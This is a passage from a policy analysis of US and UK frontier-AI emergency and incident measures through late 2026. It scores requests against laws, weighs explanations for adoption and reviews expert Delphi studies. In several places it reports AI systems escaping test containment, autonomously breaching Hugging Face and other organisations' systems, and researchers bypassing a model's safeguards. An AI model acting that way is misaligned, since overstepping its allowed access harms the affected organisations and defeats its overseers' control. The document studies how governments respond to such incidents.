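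"Unclear for AI" means that Britain's general emergency system might meet the request, but the government hasn't published enough to show that it does. The American score on item 3 is generous because it is based on state laws that cover few incidents. Those laws require state agencies to review incident reports and summarise them each year.

Three of the requested measures are binding and in place, one was binding but has been revoked, five are voluntary, three are proposed and five are absent. These counts are based on what the government addressed by each request did or, for items 2 and 9, on whichever country did more. Only item 2 is fully matched by a measure still in place, and it had just two elements.

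#### How far ahead the narrow requests were

Nine of the requests would affect companies. Items 1, 2, 4 and 5 count as narrow. The two about staff are in this group because each would collect information from a defined class of companies when a verifiable event occurs, such as a scheduled interview or an employee's disclosure. Items 15, 16 and 17 are sweeping. The requests for inspectors and for checks on frontier models are mixed. The request for checks does not specify which developers it covers or when the monitoring ends.

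A second scorer could reasonably disagree about items 4 and 7. Item 4 arguably doesn't belong in the comparison, because two of its three elements, the hotline and its trained staff, are government services. Item 7 could count as narrow, because AISI in practice tests a small group of leading developers.

| Scoring | Narrow requests in place | Sweeping requests in place | Probability of this result if scope made no difference |
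|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 29% |
| Strict: item 4 left out | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 50% |
| Generous: item 7 counted as narrow | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 18% |

The last column comes from counting combinations. In the main scoring, two of the seven narrow or sweeping requests succeeded, and both were narrow. There are 21 ways to choose two requests from seven, and in six of them both are narrow, so this would happen by chance 6 ÷ 21 = 29% of the time. Even under the generous scoring the probability is 18%, so the evidence for a general rule is weak.

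The British results fit the rule less well. None of the four narrow requests has any legal force in the UK, and the three sweeping ones don't either, unless one counts the directions in the cyber security bill. Excessive breadth therefore doesn't explain why British ministers didn't require incident reports.

### Cost, control and exact triggers

Cost to industry may decide which measures governments adopt, and California is the best example. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have controlled the release of models, then a year later signed one that mostly requires disclosure. New York dropped its own proposed ban on releases during negotiations. Even a company that asks for regulation may prefer a cheaper version. Hashim read Anthropic's October draft as a sign that the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

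But cost does not reliably predict which proposals officials will initially take up. A shared definition of loss of control would cost almost nothing, and neither country has one. Biden's reporting duty would have taken little of each company's time, and Trump revoked it. Yet Illinois enacted yearly outside audits, probably the most expensive duty in any of the three state laws. Cost matters most later, once a bill is moving and lobbyists can ask legislators to remove particular clauses.

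Illinois may have found it easier to require audits because it was the third state to legislate. Large developers were already preparing to meet the law's other requirements, so opponents had only one new duty to fight. Delaying the audits until 2028 may also have helped.

A related explanation is that governments accept duties to supply information but reject controls on what companies do. This fits the statutes well, since no law in either country expressly lets an official halt a frontier model. The best counterexample is the export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, when officials were willing to control a developer because an old law allowed it. The explanation also doesn't account for legislators cutting information duties, as New York did when it dropped most near-miss reports. Those reports would have given officials a lot of information without letting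 them stop anything.

Exact triggers have a good record in the states. All three state laws use the same computing threshold and $500 million revenue threshold, so a company can work out whether it is covered without asking a regulator. Biden's duty used the same computing threshold but did not last. The voluntary framework under Trump's June order is still in place, although its threshold is classified and its "state-of-the-art" test is undefined.

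A law's exactness may be partly a result of bargaining. Companies that expect a law to pass want to know its limits, and they try to move them. California's injury requirement, for example, is exact, but it helped keep the attack on Hugging Face outside the reporting duty.

### Instruments, states and parties

The choice of legal instrument explains why measures ended better than it explains why they were adopted. Trump could end Biden's reporting duty with a signature, and he later replaced Biden's national security memorandum the same way. No legislature has repealed any of the statutes on the scorecard, but the US AI Safety Institute survived without a statute of its own. There is also no public sign of the Pentagon's committee on future AI, which suggests that a statute doesn't guarantee action.

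State legislatures were more productive than Congress. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) counted more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number. Almost 150 of them, or about one in eight, became law. None of the AI bills in Congress that Saxena counted had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. The state figures cover deepfakes, biased decision-making and much else, so bills on frontier models may pass at a different rate.

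The states have an advantage partly because there are fifty of them. Only three, or 6%, have passed a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents. If each state independently had a 6% chance of passing one, the chance that at least one would do so is about 95% (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). The states didn't decide independently, since New York and Illinois borrowed from California, but an advocate who fails in one state can still try another, and one state's law can reach most of the American industry. British advocates who fail to persuade ministers have no comparable alternative.

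California's SB 1047 is the best counterexample to the explanation that measures were adopted because they went through a state rather than Congress. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A state can pass a frontier AI law more easily than Congress can, but many of the leading developers are based in California, and companies have more influence over a governor who depends on them for jobs and tax revenue.

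A change of party ended Biden's order, but party differences explain the other outcomes much less well. Democratic legislatures passed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, but Democratic governors vetoed the first and weakened the second. Labour won a large majority in 2024 but hasn't introduced the AI bill it promised. AISI has operated under three prime ministers from two parties.

Republicans have also asked for more control over AI than Biden did. A Republican co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, and Republican Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill switch bill in the Senate on 16 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Senators told the same outlet that neither that bill nor its rivals were advancing. By then the parties disagreed less about the danger, but agreement between individual members hadn't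 led to a vote.

### China, the fear of abuse and the neglected drills

In May 2026, Trump called off his order on frontier models, citing competition with China. He signed a very similar order 12 days later, when that rivalry hadn't changed, so competition with China can't explain both decisions.

Worry about China also gives officials reasons to regulate. If a model can find flaws in American power grids, the government will want to test it early and keep foreigners from using it. The June export controls followed that reasoning. Because worry about China can explain both lighter and heavier regulation, the explanation is hard to disprove and doesn't help much in predicting what a president will do next.

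The broadest proposals may have failed because people feared that officials would abuse a power to halt AI. Yet Parliament gave British ministers far broader emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which suggests that a country can accept powers it fears if they cover floods and epidemics as well as companies.

The fear of abuse has shaped the wording of proposals, most obviously Anthropic's, but it is not known whether that fear has defeated any of them. Congress hasn't voted on any bill to halt AI models, so no member has had to explain a vote against one.

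There is no public sign of a regular programme of AI emergency drills, and none of these explanations accounts for that. Drills cost companies little, give officials no new powers and don't upset either party, and nobody lobbied against them. But no official had to hold one by a particular date.

Deadlines may help explain which measures were adopted. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports, and it sent its survey two days early. Trump gave his agencies 60 days to produce the testing framework, and they finished on time. The AI Action Plan set no date for adding AI to CISA's playbooks, and four months later the work was unfinished. The Pentagon's committee is a counterexample, since its statutory deadline seems to have had no effect. This may be because the White House can press an agency every week, while Congress usually learns of a missed deadline months later.

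### Whether the shocks of 2026 moved policy

People who work on AI safety have long expected governments to act only after a frightening event. Several such events happened in 2026, and officials responded to all of them in some way.

| Event | Official step that followed | Gap | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April | Trump's order on early access, 2 June | About two months | No |
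| Researchers get around Fable 5's safeguards | Export controls, 12 June | Not public | Yes, for 18 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, made public 16 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced, 23 July | 7 days | No, a bill |
| Same attack | California sues OpenAI, 16 November | Four months | Relies on existing law; not yet decided |
| Further disclosures, August and September | White House accord, 29 September | 19 days after a new Anthropic disclosure | No |
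| Elections, 3 November | Outline of the SAFE AI Act, 19 November | 16 days | No, a draft |

#### Mythos Preview

The link between Mythos Preview and federal policy is unusually well documented. Anthropic had said the model was too dangerous for public release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported that the model partly inspired the order Trump shelved in May, and described the June version as a major shift from his earlier hands-off approach. Trump had spent 2025 removing AI rules, but a demonstration of what a model could do led him to change course before any disaster had occurred.

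IAPS also sent the White House a memo about Mythos Preview, asking for better protection of model weights, more information sharing between agencies and companies, stronger testing and emergency planning, according to Diplo's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*. Trump's June order covered testing and some information sharing. Those were also the measures agencies could build from what they already had, so the overlap is weak evidence that the memo influenced the order.

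#### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, it said it expected such incidents "to become more commonplace" (Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*). The White House first responded publicly by saying it was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). The members of Congress sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act introduced their bill that day and cited the attack, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, though they had drafted the bill earlier.

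Another seven weeks passed before the Senate began questioning OpenAI. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation in September (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). Lawmakers from both parties sent separate demands for information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). California's attorney general went further that month and issued a subpoena.

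By 6 December, 143 days had passed since Hugging Face made the attack public. Congress passed the Patriot Act in less than a third of that time after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The comparison is unfair in one way, since the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but it suggests that Congress skips its usual delays only after an incident does visible damage.

#### The later disclosures and the accord

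Anthropic then reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. Several escapes at three companies were much harder to attribute to one company's poor engineering than a single escape would have been.

Trump responded with the voluntary accord of 29 September, which lets AI companies abandon its safety controls at any time. His vice president presented it as proof that the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump also signed an executive order that day requiring federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

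On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which may have kept the accord from fading after the ceremony. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted a charter within two weeks (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also started a 120-day clock, which runs until about mid-February 2027, and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

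Trump's administration was asking companies for incident reports less than two years after he had ended a legal duty to report on training and safety tests, but it didn't restore any legal duty. But the FTC can investigate companies for deceptive conduct, so its chairman's involvement gives them a reason to keep their public promises.

On 3 December, the task force and company leaders set deadlines for the accord's four main goals, though the accord was still nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Officials can do little if the companies don't comply, but if they do, their auditors will be in place at least a year before Illinois's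 compulsory audits begin.

#### Polls

Polls taken after the summer's incidents found strong support for regulation. In a September poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, six in ten American adults thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October found that most voters wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

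Support for a complete stop was much lower when pollsters offered other choices. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for the pace of development, and 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

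These results are evidence against the view that Washington avoided binding standards because voters would dislike them. They are weaker evidence that the incidents changed people's minds. Quinnipiac had asked in March whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the September result was little different, with 53% expecting more harm. People may already have been worried, and the incidents may have given politicians more reason to notice.

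#### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next day, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) estimated that the party might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. It suggested that AI hadn't decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But Leading the Future, the AI industry's campaign group, lost the only competitive race it entered, while groups that supported AI safety did well. Members of Congress therefore have less reason to fear the industry's money.

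Hashim expected a federal law to pass in early 2027, with tough safety standards and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. On Hashim's numbers, Democrats would hold 56 Senate seats and need four Republican senators to end debate. Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president still has a veto. Overriding it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would be 11 senators and 29 representatives short.

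The proposals got stronger after the election. Within a month, Congress had the SAFE AI Act draft, the MONITOR Act and a new version of the FRONTIER Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a "remarkable shift." The election may explain some of this, but writing a long bill takes more than a month, so the sponsors had probably started earlier.

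#### What the timing suggests

All the binding laws on the scorecard came before the attack on Hugging Face. California, New York and Congress had enacted theirs by the end of March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed its law ten days before the attack became public. Legislators reached those laws through ordinary bargaining, which often took a year or more. The summer's incidents have so far led to voluntary promises, investigations and bills.

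That doesn't prove shocks are useless, because many state legislatures had finished their main sessions by July and Congress was busy with an election. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis or an election can briefly open a "policy window", when advocates can attach a solution they already have to a problem that suddenly seems urgent. If Kingdon is right, measures introduced after a shock should have been devised before it, and the chance to pass them should fade quickly.

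The AI Kill Switch Act fits the first prediction, as does the revival of the licensing and halting powers that Gladstone proposed in 2024. This is weak evidence, because nearly every possible AI policy had been suggested by 2026. The second prediction has been wrong so far, since the December bills were stronger than the July ones. But new incidents and an election kept attention on the subject, so a better test will be whether Congress is still interested after a spring without either.

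### What RAND's experts thought would work

In January and February 2025, just as Trump was removing Biden's AI policies, Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 American experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure that might make a catastrophe less likely. Their study, which RAND published in March 2026, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. The experts doubted that most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and their doubts about feasibility grew over the three rounds.

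| Measure | Experts' view | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Among the two most promising | Two states protect some insiders |
| Voluntary safety standards | Among the two most promising | CAISI agreements, the June order and the September accord |
| Mandatory audits | Among the least promising | Illinois enacted them, starting in 2028 |
| Government restrictions on actors | Among the least promising | Export controls on two models for 18 days; several bills |
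| Mandatory safety standards | Among the least promising | Proposed in Congress |

The experts were largely right about voluntary standards, which became the main federal approach under a president who disliked regulation. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and Congress has not yet passed comprehensive legislation. Hashim's forecast for early 2027 contradicts theirs, so one of the two may look wrong within months.

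The experts were most clearly wrong about Illinois, where legislators made audits compulsory less than 18 months after the experts had ranked them near the bottom. The ranking wasn't purely a forecast, since an expert could have thought audits were feasible but wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. The experts also preferred measures that states and companies could take without the federal government. Illinois did act on its own, so they were right about where progress would come from, but they underestimated how demanding the measures could be.

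Fewer disclosure measures were adopted than the experts hoped. Romanosky and colleagues suggested legal safe harbours to protect outside researchers who test a model for dangers and report what they find, but none of the measures on the scorecard includes one. State incident reporting collects some of the same information by compelling the developer to provide it rather than rewarding whoever finds the problem.

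A ThinkTankWeekly summary of the study by Romanosky and colleagues lists average effectiveness ratings of 3.3 for measures aimed at developers, 3.0 for ordinary users and 2.3 for malicious users. The summary doesn't give the rating scale and counts 16 experts instead of 24, so only the order of the ratings is of much use. That order makes sense because a law can influence a company more easily than it can influence a terrorist.

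The experts could doubt that Congress would do much about AI and still consider it dangerous. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a larger Delphi study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

### Whether modest proposals were written to pass

Think tanks often consider what officials will accept when choosing what to propose. RAND did this openly in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, which selected actions for businesses and civil society that were "feasible under existing legal and market conditions". Romanosky and colleagues likewise advised decision-makers to concentrate on promising measures that don't need the federal government.

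Finding out what officials would accept before recommending it is sensible advice, but it makes comparisons between narrow and sweeping requests unreliable. Suppose a researcher learns that officials would accept an incident reporting law and then recommends one. The recommendation will be narrow and will succeed, but its narrowness may not have helped. Another think tank that reduced a licensing scheme to a reporting duty might still fail if officials weren't interested in the subject.

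The best way to guard against this problem is to compare broad and narrow versions proposed by the same people. Scott Wiener's two California bills come closest, and the narrower one became law. New York's governor also signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating a narrower version. These cases are better evidence that narrowness helps than the counts are, but both come from states where a governor could veto the bill and a large technology industry was lobbying, so we can't infer from them whether a narrower request would have persuaded a British minister.

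The list of seventeen is biased toward specific requests, because each had to be specific enough to compare with a law. Specific requests may be easier to adopt, but the scorecard can't show whether they are, because it leaves out vague calls for governments to "strengthen oversight".

Three years is also a short time in which to judge. The Gladstone plan's licensing and emergency powers have been public for less than three years, and CLTR's request for British emergency powers for about 15 months. But time alone doesn't explain the results. The oldest request on the list, from August 2023, is that developers tell the British government about their models. It still has no legal force there, while Illinois passed compulsory audits within a year of California's first law.

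The counts could change a lot by the summer. If Congress passed and Trump signed a law in early 2027 that combined licensing with an emergency power to halt models, two of the three sweeping requests would have been adopted, compared with two of the four narrow ones.
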